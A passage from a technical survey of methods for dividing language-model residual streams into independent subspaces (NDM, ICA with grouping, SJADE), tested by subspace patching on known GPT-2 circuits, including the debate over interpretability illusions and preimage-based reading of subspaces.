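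- Two-dimensional sources whose density stays the same after a 90-degree rotation.
- Two-dimensional sources whose coordinates are only weakly dependent, according to a criterion by Takano.

The circle belongs to the first kind. But a feature group usually looks more like a star, with one arm for each feature. The rock-paper-scissors hand has three arms 120 degrees apart, so it is neither elliptical nor unchanged by a 90-degree rotation. In a block of 32 dimensions, only the result for elliptical sources applies. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for the structure we expect in a language model, although the method often works outside the proven cases.

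*Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2007) shows how grouping can also find the sizes of the subspaces. The procedure applies the functions cos(u) and cos(2u) to every ICA coordinate and computes the correlations between the results. For the circle, cos x and cos y are strongly correlated even though x and y are not. The procedure links two coordinates if the combined strength of these correlations exceeds a threshold, and every set of linked coordinates becomes a subspace. The number of comparisons grows at most quadratically with the number of coordinates.

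They tested this on six three-dimensional sources and on two collections of ten two-dimensional ones, with shapes such as letters and cartoon faces. With 20,000 samples and a threshold already known to work well, the average error was between 0.5% and 0.75% of the maximum possible. The largest threshold that gave the best result was on average two to five times the smallest, depending on the collection, so the threshold did not have to be exact.

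A fixed threshold is riskier in a language model. GPT-2 Small's 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs, and one false link is enough to join two subspaces. If weak dependence is common, chains of links could join most of the space into one block.

Clustering is less sensitive to single links. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues estimated the mutual information between every pair of ICA coordinates. They connected the coordinates in a network, with stronger connections between more dependent pairs, and cut it where the connections were weak. This recovered ten sources with two to five dimensions each, 30 dimensions in total, from 30,000 samples.

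They also applied the method to 4,800 computer-generated images of faces, first compressed to 60 dimensions with PCA. They asked for four subspaces, which corresponded mostly to the mouth, eyebrows, facial profile and eyes. The result is encouraging because nobody had labeled the parts of the face, although they chose the number of subspaces themselves.

Both grouping methods compare coordinates only in pairs, so they can miss dependence that appears only among three or more, as in the earlier example of three coins. Póczos and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparison is sometimes insufficient. The methods also work on whitened data, and undoing the whitening can leave the subspaces no longer orthogonal. But they have no minimum unit size, so they can isolate a variable that needs only two or three dimensions, which standard NDM could not do in GPT-2 Small. They are a reasonable choice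 when finding small subspaces matters more than keeping the subspaces orthogonal.

### Joint block diagonalization

Theis's SJADE algorithm finds both the rotation and the groups from the same fourth-order statistics. These are averages of products of four coordinates, corrected so that they are zero for Gaussian data. They are also zero whenever the four coordinates come from more than one independent source. For the whitened circle, the statistic for x, x, y, y is −0.5. If z is an independent coordinate, the statistic for x, x, z, z is 0.

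For d coordinates, the simplest version arranges these statistics into d² matrices of size d × d. In the correct rotation, all of them are zero outside the same blocks. SJADE finds this rotation in three steps:

1. Whiten the data and compute the matrices.
2. Find one rotation that makes all the matrices as close to diagonal as possible, by minimizing the sum of their squared off-diagonal entries. The algorithm does this by turning two coordinates at a time.
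3. Average the rotated matrices, treat entries below a threshold as zero, and reorder the coordinates so that the remaining entries form blocks.

The second step usually cannot achieve full diagonalization, because a source with several dimensions leaves some nonzero entries off the diagonal. Theis proved that a correct block solution, with suitable axes inside each block, is still a local minimum, though other local minima may exist.

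To test the last two steps, Theis generated 100 matrices of size 40 × 40, with ten blocks of one to six dimensions. A random rotation hid the blocks, and the added noise had about a third of the signal's power. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm recovered all ten blocks and their sizes. This is a harder grouping problem than those in the ICA tests, but the matrices were synthetic, so the test left out errors from estimating them from data. In the ten-dimensional test on actual mixtures described earlier, SJADE split one source in two.

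Theis used a threshold of 0.1 for the synthetic matrices, 0.015 for the ten-dimensional mixtures and 0.01 for the mixtures with Gaussian sources, and called the choice "non-trivial". NDM also applies a threshold, but to an estimate of mutual information, which measures every kind of dependence. SJADE can miss dependence that leaves the fourth-order statistics at zero.

Fourth powers also make the method sensitive to extreme values. In one 32-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn found that activations usually had lengths of 10 to 50, but the end-of-text token's was about 2,000. In a fourth-order average, one activation of length 2,000 counts as much as 2.56 million activations of length 50. SJADE therefore suits problems with moderate dimensions, many samples and few outliers, and on a language model, it would need some protection against them.

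### At the width of a language model

Researchers have run ICA at this width, but apparently without the grouping step. When Liu and Han ran the standard algorithm on a million raw activations per layer, it fully converged in only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length 1 first raised this to 8, and the looser convergence test described earlier raised it to 10. In the layers that still failed, they halved the number of directions until the algorithm succeeded, but the remaining directions no longer cover the whole space.

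Annotators found a usable label for 142 of 150 randomly chosen components from GPT-2 Small and two newer models. The labels included words, phrases, topics and positions. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) reports similar results for a model that processes images and text. ICA with 740 components on that model's residual stream gave directions for kinds of objects, positions in the image and colors. Neither work groups the directions into subspaces. If several components respond to different positions, for example, grouping would test whether they are parts of one position variable.

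Grouping the coordinates would take little compute, since the cosine correlations for GPT-2 Small fit into one 768 × 768 matrix and Liu and Han have released their fitted components. Deciding how much dependence should link two coordinates is harder, because most of them are probably a little dependent.

Theis ran the full SJADE algorithm only on mixtures with five and ten dimensions. With 768 dimensions, the simplest version would have to store about 350 billion numbers, or 1.4 terabytes at four bytes each. Theis mentions versions that use as few as d matrices (768 here), which would need less than 2 gigabytes. Memory is therefore not a fundamental obstacle, but estimating the statistics accurately might be.

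Huang and Hahn did not include ICA among their baselines, though a comparison between NDM and ICA followed by grouping would be useful. Szabó and colleagues point out that in earlier computer studies, algorithms that searched for subspaces directly were no more efficient than ICA with grouping, and sometimes gave worse results. These findings make ICA with grouping a more demanding baseline than PCA, but the problems studied were far smaller than a residual stream, so we can't use them to predict the outcome for a language model.

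### Training the rotation against neural networks

Huang and Hahn also tried two adversarial methods, which train a neural network to detect dependence between two subspaces while optimizing the rotation to make that detection fail. Both methods split the space into two blocks of fixed size, X and Z.

The first uses a neural estimate of mutual information. A network T receives one subspace activation from each block and returns a number. Some pairs (x, z) come from the same activation, while in other pairs (x, z′) the two parts come from different activations. The estimate is

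I(X, Z) = max over T of { E[T(x, z)] − log E[exp T(x, z′)] },

where E stands for the average over pairs. If the blocks share information, T can learn to give matching pairs higher values than mismatched ones, and the estimate rises. Training adjusts T to raise the estimate and R to lower it.

This did not work well. When Huang and Hahn measured mutual information with the KSG estimator during training, they saw no significant decrease.

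The formula suggests one possible reason. For any T, the expression in braces is at most the true mutual information, and only the best T reaches it. If T learns too slowly, training can lower the estimate by changing R to a rotation under which T does not yet detect the dependence, while the true mutual information stays high.

In the second method, one network predicts the activation in X from the one in Z, and another predicts Z from X. The networks minimize their squared errors, while R maximizes them. This method reduced mutual information more than the first did, but mutual information remained much higher than with the splitting variant of NDM, and training was harder. Huang and Hahn give no figures for either method. They caution that the poor results may be due to "difficulties in optimization rather than training objective", so the results do not rule out the approach.

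The squared error also has a weakness that better training would not remove. On the circle, the prediction of y that minimizes the squared error is the average of y given x, which is always zero. The network therefore predicts y no better than if x and y were independent, and R gets the best possible score for putting them in separate blocks. The first method could avoid this mistake, because T can learn that matching pairs satisfy x² + y² = 1.

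The comparison may also favor NDM slightly, because the KSG estimator relies on neighbor distances too. In principle, a neural estimate could be most useful for large blocks, where neighbor distances are a poor measure of dependence. For now, NDM is the safer choice because it has reduced the estimated mutual information in three language models.

### Splitting by prediction or persistence

Some recent work divides the residual stream without trying to make the parts independent. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the model's next-token prediction. The model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. Guda takes the vector of the highest-scoring token as the first direction and splits each activation into four parts:

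1. P is the component along this direction.
2. D contains the directions along which the remainders vary most between prompts, found by PCA.
3. S contains the directions of greatest variance after removing P and D.
4. F is everything else, about 99% of the dimensions or more.

The variance determines the sizes of D and S. In the experiments that alter D and S, preset limits keep D between 2 and 12 dimensions and S between 4 and 16. Because P depends on the predicted token, it changes from prompt to prompt, so the four parts do not form a single orthogonal partition with one fixed R.

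Guda applied this to 18 models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. On short questions, the effective dimension in the ten instruction-tuned models was about 4 for D and about 10.5 for S, and neither grew with the width of the residual stream. On open-ended prompts, D's effective dimension rose to 13.6, so it depends on the prompts as well as the model.

The direction of the predicted token was about 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variance. These angles are close to what chance would produce, since a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space makes an average angle of about 89 degrees with any one axis and about 87 degrees with a 12-dimensional subspace.

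In a forum post on the same work, Guda describes preliminary tests of what the parts do. While the model continued 80 open-ended prompts, Guda scrambled one part at a time by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every step, at about 70% of the model's depth. Scrambling D changed the first generated token in 64% of cases and disrupted the kind of response in 42% of outputs. Scrambling S left the first several tokens unchanged and changed the kind of response in only 9% of outputs. Scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace usually had no effect until more than 20 tokens had been generated.

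These results suggest that D matters more than S for the immediate output. But scrambling the highest-variance directions within F had nearly the same effect as scrambling S, so the boundary between S and F doesn't seem to mark a change in function. Guda therefore describes the parts as cuts through a continuum. The split is useful for studying how activations relate to the next token. But D and S come from PCA, so, as with other PCA blocks, two unrelated variables with high variance would both end up in D. F also remains a single block with thousands of dimensions.

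Persistence across tokens is another possible criterion. The topic of a text stays much the same for many tokens, while the current token changes at every step. We can look for the directions in which an activation best predicts the activations several tokens later, and separate their span from the rest of the space. This method uses the order of the tokens, which NDM ignores. Preliminary measurements on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B suggest that about 31 of its 2,304 dimensions account for most of the long-lasting information, much of it about the style, formatting and source of a document. Persistence alone could not separate two variables that last equally long, such as the topic of a document and its language.

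## Testing whether the model uses the subspaces

All of these methods find subspaces from activations alone, so they could find a subspace that is independent of the rest but doesn't affect the model's predictions. They could also spread a variable that does affect predictions over several subspaces. To check for these problems, Huang and Hahn replaced the activation in one subspace at a time and measured how the model's output changed.

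### How subspace patching works

Subspace patching uses two inputs that differ in one piece of information. The clean input is the one whose output we measure, and the corrupted input supplies the replacement. For a subspace s at a given layer and token, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean input and record its output.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save the activation h_crp at the chosen layer and token.
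3. Run it on the clean input again, pause at the same place, and rotate both activations with R.
4. Replace block s of the clean activation with block s of the corrupted one, leaving the other blocks unchanged.
5. Rotate back with Rᵀ, let the model finish, and compare the output with the first run.

The patched activation is h_cln + RₛᵀRₛ(h_crp − h_cln), where Rₛ contains the rows of R that produce block s. DAS uses the same swap but adjusts the rotation until the swap has the desired effect. Here the rotation is already fixed and was trained without using the model's output.

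In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the clean activation is rock with heads, (½, √3/2, 1), and the corrupted one is scissors with heads, (−1, 0, 1). Under the correct split, patching the xy block gives exactly scissors with heads, and patching the z block changes nothing. If we split the space into xz and y instead, patching xz gives (−1, √3/2, 1) and patching y gives (½, 0, 1). Neither point corresponds to a hand, so the rest of the network would receive an input it never normally gets.

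### Five tests on known circuits

To judge a patch, we need to know where the model stores a piece of information and how it uses that information. Huang and Hahn used two circuits, or groups of components that perform a task together, that other researchers had already identified in GPT-2 Small.

Kevin Wang and colleagues described the first in 2022. It performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means working out who receives something. For example, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, the information moves as follows:

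- By the end of layer 4, attention heads have copied each name to the token after it, so *went* carries the information that the previous token was *John*.
- By the end of layer 6, the second *John* carries the information that this name came second in the opening clause.
- By the end of layer 8, other heads have copied that position, and the name *John* itself, to the last token.
- In the remaining layers, "name mover" heads use this information to ignore *John*, attend to *Mary* and copy it to the output.

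Michael Hanna and colleagues described the second circuit in 2023. It completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the 32 to the last token. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), or blocks of neurons, in layers 8 to 11 then raise the probability of numbers above 32.

| Test | Information changed | Patched after layer | Patched at | Corrupted input |
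|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous token | 4 | The tokens after both names | Names swapped in the opening clause |
| 2 | Position of the repeated name | 6 | Second mention of that name | Names swapped in the opening clause |
| 3 | Position of the repeated name | 8 | Last token | Names swapped in the opening clause |
| 4 | The repeated name itself | 8 | Last token | Names swapped everywhere |
| 5 | Last two digits of the starting year | 9 | Last token | Starting year ends in 01 |

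One kind of name swap changes the position of the repeated name, and the other changes which name is repeated. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats *John*, but *John* now comes first. "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" repeats *Mary* instead, and the repeated name still comes second.

After a successful patch in test 1, the position of *and* encodes *John* as the previous token, and the position of *went* encodes *Mary*. At the second *John*, the model therefore finds the wrong earlier position and passes that position on, so the name mover heads ignore *Mary* instead of *John*.

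Huang and Hahn patched activations at points where the model has finished collecting the information but has not yet used it. If they patched the previous token after layer 3, a head in layer 4 could write the original information back. If they patched it after layer 5, heads in layer 5 would already have passed the original information on. In both cases, patching even the right subspace could have little effect.

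For the four IOI tests, the effect of a patch is the drop in the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. For the year test, it is the drop in the total probability of all valid years. Each result is an average over 1,000 sentences with random names or years and varied templates.

### Measuring concentration with the Gini coefficient

If one subspace holds the information, patching it should have a large effect, while patching any other should do almost nothing. Huang and Hahn summarize this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. For S subspaces with effects Δ₁, …, Δ_S, it is

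G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

It is 0 when all effects are equal and 1 − 1/S when only one subspace has an effect. If we sort the effects from smallest to largest, it can also be written as

G = Σᵢ (2i − S − 1) Δᵢ / (S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

The published data for the year test show how this works. NDM divided layer 9 into 13 subspaces. Patching them one at a time lowered the probability of valid years by these numbers of percentage points, in ascending order:

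0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 1.2, 1.8, 1.9, 5.4, 29.7

The effects sum to 45.0, and one subspace accounts for 66% of that. With S = 13, the weights 2i − S − 1 run from −12 to 12 in steps of two. The largest effect contributes 12 × 29.7 = 356.4, the second largest contributes 10 × 5.4 = 54, and the full weighted sum is 420.6. Dividing by 13 × 45.0 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.72. The maximum for 13 subspaces is 0.92.

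Dividing by the sum treats each effect as a share of a total. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this is correct to first order. When the output responds roughly linearly to the patch, the effects of patching orthogonal parts add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can then have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output the opposite way. All 13 effects in the year test are positive, so there is no sign of such cancellation.

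Huang and Hahn consider a coefficient above 0.6 satisfactory, based on a few examples. In one example with a coefficient of 0.46, the largest of 11 effects is only 28% of the sum, and the next is 22%. The cutoff is reasonable given these examples, but it has no theoretical basis.

The Gini coefficient measures how the effect is distributed, not its size, so a partition could score well even if its best subspace changed the output only slightly.

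### Correcting for dimension and variance

A partition could get a high coefficient simply by having one huge subspace and many tiny ones, because the huge one would contain almost everything. Even with the block sizes that NDM found in layer 4, an effect spread evenly over all 768 dimensions would give a coefficient of 0.28. Huang and Hahn therefore also compute the coefficient after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension.

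A partition could also score well on this second measure by putting most of the variance into a few dimensions, as PCA does. Those dimensions would have a large effect for every kind of information. The third score therefore divides each effect by the subspace's total variance.

In the year test, the most important subspace has 64 dimensions (8% of the space) and accounts for about 4% of the variance. Its effect is 11 times the next largest per dimension and almost 14 times the next largest per unit of variance. The corrected coefficients are 0.67 and 0.78.

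The variance correction also has a weakness, because a few extreme activations can dominate the variance. In test 3, the subspace with the largest effect has only 32 dimensions, and patching it lowers the logit difference by 2.31. The next two subspaces lower it by 0.78 and 0.30. The uncorrected coefficient is 0.63. Dividing by dimension raises it to 0.70, but dividing by variance lowers it to 0.38. The end-of-text token has a very large activation in the 32-dimensional subspace, like the one described earlier, which probably inflates the variance and makes the subspace look less important than it is.

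### How NDM compares with the baselines

The overall score is the average of 15 coefficients, three for each test. Huang and Hahn compared NDM with the unrotated space, a random rotation and two versions of PCA, all with the block sizes that NDM had found. They also built a partition with its own block sizes from clusters of SAE features.

| Partition | Mean, uncorrected | Mean, per dimension | Mean, per variance | Overall |
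|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SAE-feature clusters | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, highest variance in smallest blocks | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| PCA, highest variance in largest blocks | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Unrotated space | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NDM clearly does better than PCA and the random rotation, so it finds structure that variance alone does not reveal. The comparison with SAE-feature clusters is closer than the overall scores suggest. Before correction, the two methods are almost tied, and the clusters win two of the five tests:

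| Test | NDM, uncorrected | Clusters, uncorrected | NDM, per dimension | Clusters, per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: previous token | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| 2: position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| 3: position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 4: repeated name | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 5: starting year | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The clusters' scores fall sharply after we divide them by dimension. This suggests that much of their effect comes from large subspaces, which may contain many other kinds of information. NDM is therefore better for finding a small, specific subspace, though the clusters do about as well if we only want to know that most of the effect lies in one subspace.

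NDM's clearest success is test 1. Patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowers the logit difference by 3.60, while the second-largest effect is 0.03. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that GPT-2's logit difference averages about 3.5 on similar sentences, so patching this one subspace roughly cancels the model's preference for the correct name.

Test 4 gives the weakest result. Its uncorrected coefficient is 0.50, so the identity of the repeated name seems to be spread over several subspaces. Training may have failed to gather it into one subspace, or the model may store a name in more than one form.

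### What changed the scores

Huang and Hahn trained partitions with 24 combinations of search number, merging threshold and merging interval. The overall scores range from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. The largest search number gave the best results on average, 0.66 compared with 0.60 for the smallest, but the benefit depended on the merging threshold:

| Merging threshold (interval 8,000 steps) | Search number 16,384 | Search number 81,920 | Search number 409,600 |
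|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The longer merging interval also helped, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.61 for the shorter one. The highest scores came from the largest search number and the longer interval, which also require the most computation, so more computation might improve the partitions further.

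The distance measure made less difference. With the two smaller search numbers, Euclidean and cosine distance scored within 0.02 of each other. With the largest, Euclidean distance scored 0.71 at both thresholds tested, while cosine distance scored 0.65 and 0.68.

The text corpus mattered more. With the largest search number and thresholds of 0.04 and 0.05, partitions trained on activations from OpenWebText scored 0.61 and 0.60, compared with 0.71 for both MiniPile partitions. The drop affected tests 2 to 5 but not test 1. A previous token exists in almost any text, while the circuits behind the other tests may need particular patterns, such as repeated names or year ranges. A more varied corpus could contain more of these patterns, which would fit Huang and Hahn's guess that MiniPile's diversity helped.

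### How much the scores prove

Huang and Hahn chose the best of the 24 settings using the same five tests that they used to report its score. Some of the 0.71 may therefore reflect luck, and a partition trained with the same settings might score lower on a new circuit. But this selection can't explain the whole lead over the baselines, because 22 of the 24 settings scored above the clusters' 0.56, the best score among 13 published cluster configurations.

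The coefficient's maximum, 1 − 1/S, also favors partitions with more subspaces, since it rises from 0.80 for five subspaces to 0.92 for 13. NDM's best partition has 11, 11, 12 and 13 subspaces in the four layers tested, while the clusters produced 7, 8, 9 and 7. If we divide every coefficient by its maximum, NDM's overall score becomes 0.78 and the clusters' 0.65, so NDM's lead shrinks only slightly. The same division reverses the order of the uncorrected averages, putting the clusters ahead with 0.78 to NDM's 0.75.

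The same adjustment narrows the gap between NDM's own settings. With the largest search number and the shorter interval, a threshold of 0.02 gave only five or six subspaces per layer and a score of 0.57. Relative to the maximum, that score is about 0.70, compared with 0.78 for the best setting, so the higher threshold still does better.

The five tests also overlap, because four use the same circuit, and tests 2 and 3 follow the same information from one token to another. Both circuits handle artificial sentences with a fixed structure. The results are good evidence that NDM isolates several variables that GPT-2 Small uses, but they cover only a few of the 47 subspaces in these four layers.

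### Stored knowledge against context in larger models

No comparably detailed circuits were available for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, so Huang and Hahn created a conflict between two sources of information. Each prompt contains a false statement, such as "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature", and ends with an incomplete version for the model to finish, "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can answer *Physics* from knowledge stored in its weights or copy *Literature* from the context.

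The experiment uses two kinds of corrupted input. The first replaces both mentions of the name with an invented one. The model has no stored facts about an invented person, but it can still copy from the context. The second replaces only the first mention, so the false statement is about somebody else. The model is then less likely to copy it, but can still recall the facts about Max Planck.

If a subspace carries information only for recalling stored knowledge, patching it from the first corrupted input should make the context answer more common, and patching it from the second should change little. A subspace used only for copying from the context should show the opposite pattern. Because the exact mechanisms are unknown, Huang and Hahn patched the chosen subspace at every token position. Each invented name had the same number of tokens as the real one, so the positions matched.

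The names came from the 927 prize winners in RAVEL, a dataset of facts about people, places and other entities. Huang and Hahn kept only those whose field was a single token that the model could name correctly when there was no conflict, which left 552 people for Qwen and 719 for Gemma. They patched the residual stream after the attention step of layer 11 in Qwen, which has 28 layers, and layer 9 in Gemma, which has 26. They expected the middle layers to be most useful, because by then the model has begun to retrieve both answers but may not have settled on one.

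Without patching, Qwen gave the context answer about 60% of the time. Patching the whole activation from the first corrupted input raised this to 100%, while patching it from the second made the model always give the stored answer. Two subspaces separated these effects:

- Subspace 2, with 256 of the 1,536 dimensions, also raised the context answer to 100% when patched from the first corrupted input. Patching it from the second left the answers as they were.
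- Subspace 10, with 64 dimensions, had an effect only when patched from the second corrupted input.

Gemma also had some subspaces with a strong effect for one corrupted input and a negligible effect for the other. Huang and Hahn ran the same experiment with the unrotated space, a random rotation and both versions of PCA. In those partitions, subspaces with a strong effect for one corrupted input usually had a strong effect for the other too. The separation therefore depends on how the space is partitioned.

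Huang and Hahn say these subspaces "mediate" the two routes, not that they contain the knowledge itself. A subspace could instead hold the person's name, which the model uses to look up the fact, or a signal that the name has appeared before. They also don't expect every subspace in a perfect partition to serve only one route, since both routes may need some of the same information.

Part of the separation could also come from the design of the inputs. The second corrupted input leaves the final mention of Max Planck unchanged. If a subspace encodes only the name at the current position, patching it from that input changes nothing at the final mention, where the model needs to recall the fact. Such a subspace would appear to matter only for recalling stored knowledge, even if the model also used it to find the matching name in the context. A third input that changes only the final name would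 help show whether the model uses the subspace for both.

As with GPT-2, Huang and Hahn tried several training settings, eight for Qwen and ten for Gemma, and reported the best. They did not summarize the separation in a single score, so the effect of this selection is harder to judge.

### How patching can mislead

All of these results assume that if patching a subspace changes the output in the expected way, the model normally uses that subspace for the same purpose. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can be false. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

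h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, replacing its value for x = 1 with its value for x = 5. The hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the model outputs for x = 5. But the patch changes the output through the second unit, which is never active in normal use.

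They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small when they used DAS to look for a single direction that holds the position of the repeated name. They searched both the MLP neurons and the residual stream in layer 8. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
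| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching all the MLP neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer, but patching just one direction in their activations removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output was removed. The corresponding removal made little difference for the direction learned in the residual stream, which also closely matched the direction to which the name mover heads are most sensitive.

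Makelov and colleagues found a slightly stronger illusion with 100-dimensional subspaces, which are about as large as many of NDM's, than with single directions. They also found misleading directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so these directions can exist even when the MLP has learned nothing. They recommend patching in the residual stream and checking any result with other evidence.

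Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped create DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test. In the three-unit network, even the direction of the third unit, which carries the signal, has a disconnected part. If we remove that part and again patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject this direction, which is the correct one.

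Wu and colleagues also interpret the MLP result differently. Since the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers, they regard it as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large partial effect still matters, because three such components together could flip the answer. Both groups found a useful direction in the residual stream at this layer, where Wu and colleagues measured a success rate of about 70%. They mainly disagree about whether effects through normally inactive pathways count as illusions or as facts about the network's geometry.

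### Whether NDM avoids the problem

Huang and Hahn give three reasons to trust their patching results. NDM reduces dependence between subspaces instead of maximizing the effect of a patch. They patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. They also examined what the subspaces encode and found it usually made sense.

The first reason is the strongest. In the three-unit network, every activation has the form (x, 0) in the plane of the first two units. If we split this plane into the misleading direction and the one perpendicular to it, both coordinates equal x/√2, so each determines the other. NDM would avoid this split. If x is spread evenly over an interval, the summed neighbor distances are 41% larger than for a split along the original axes.

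Research on DAS supports this reasoning. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training methods that reward larger effects tend to select directions whose effects are exaggerated. In CausalGym, a benchmark for such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times that of patching the whole activation. Changing the training objective to aim for the effect the network normally produces, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess. NDM is what they call a "representation-only" method, because its objective doesn't depend on the effect of patching. Huang and Hahn did use patching scores to choose their settings, but picking one of 24 settings leaves far less room for exaggeration than adjusting a whole rotation.

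Patching in the residual stream is less reliable than Makelov and colleagues' results suggest. Tanyel and Ayvaz found exaggerated effects at most of the residual stream locations they examined. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that can occur without a dormant direction. Suppose one direction distinguishes *man* from *woman* and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along a direction halfway between them makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although the model doesn't use gender to determine it. The paper reports such cases in language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

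For NDM, a parasite feature would require a subspace that contains parts of two unrelated variables. The training objective discourages this, but some subspaces in the toy networks remained mixed, and the merging threshold allows some dependence between subspaces. NDM therefore protects against parasite features only to the extent that training makes the subspaces independent.

Huang and Hahn also argue that nearly independent subspaces can be recombined without creating unnatural activations. This would be an important advantage, because *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* found that a wide range of patching methods create unnatural activations, and that these can trigger hidden pathways. The argument is sound for exactly independent subspaces, but for real partitions it needs a direct check, such as measuring how far patched activations lie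 from natural ones.

A more demanding test would apply NDM to models with added artificial pathways and check whether its subspaces avoid them. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds such pathways to existing models without changing their behavior on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know where the pathways are, they can tell when a patch succeeds by triggering one, and can score methods for detecting such cases.

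No other group appears to have published a replication of NDM yet. Huang and Hahn have released their code and trained rotations, so others could repeat the five tests with new random seeds or run them on circuits that weren't used to choose the settings.

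## Reading what each subspace encodes

To show by patching that a subspace matters for a task, we must already know which piece of information to change. No such test exists for most of NDM's subspaces. To find out what they encode, Huang and Hahn looked at which inputs produce similar activations within a subspace and what those inputs have in common.

### Preimages

The idea comes from an earlier method by the same two researchers and others. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, describe the information in an activation by its preimage, the set of inputs that give nearly the same activation. If an activation encodes only that the subject is John, its preimage contains both "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", but no sentences about Mary. Let z be the activation we want to read, f the function that turns an input x into an activation, and D a measure of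 distance. The preimage is then

{ x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }.

The researcher chooses both D and the threshold ε. Huang and colleagues adjusted ε until the inputs within that threshold shared something coherent, so a preimage suggests a hypothesis about what an activation encodes but doesn't test it.

InversionView can't search every possible input because there are far too many, so it trains a second language model to generate inputs from an activation. It then runs each generated input through the original model and discards those whose activations are too far from the given one. The generator can still miss whole kinds of inputs that would pass this check, which would make the activation seem to encode more than it does.

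One of the method's test cases was a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. After the first layer, the inputs in a preimage shared the letter and its count. After the next layer moved this information to the position where the model gives its answer, the inputs still shared the count, but the letter varied. Preimages can therefore show what information a model keeps and what it drops. In GPT-2 Small, the readings agreed with those of Kevin Wang and colleagues for 23 of the 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit.

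### Searching within one subspace

For NDM's subspaces, Huang and Hahn replaced the generator with a search through stored activations:

1. Run GPT-2 Small on 2,000 passages from MiniPile, 1,000 IOI prompts and 1,000 prompts from the year test. Store the activation at every token, which gives 1,178,970 activations per site.
2. Rotate the activations with R, cut them into blocks and build a separate search index for each subspace.
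3. Pick one activation as the query, and retrieve all the others whose cosine similarity to it in that subspace is above 0.85.
4. Read the text around each retrieved token and look for what the examples share.

Searching a database is easier than training a generator, but it can only find text that the database contains. A query from an unusual passage may have few matches even if the subspace encodes something simple.

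Sometimes the shared information comes from words far back in the text. To help find these words, Huang and Hahn estimated how much each earlier token contributes to the similarity. They advise caution in using these scores, which tend to concentrate on the most recent token.

The search works better in a subspace than in the whole space, because inputs rarely match in every respect. Each MiniPile passage has only one token at position 118, and the prompts are too short to reach it, so at most 2,000 stored activations come from that position. If one token in 50 is *a*, about 40 of these activations are for *a*. If the previous token also had to be *under*, we would probably find no match except the query.

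A subspace with large activations can also hide the others. Suppose two activations both have length a in subspace A and length b in subspace B. Their similarity in the joint space is

(a² cos_A + b² cos_B) / (a² + b²),

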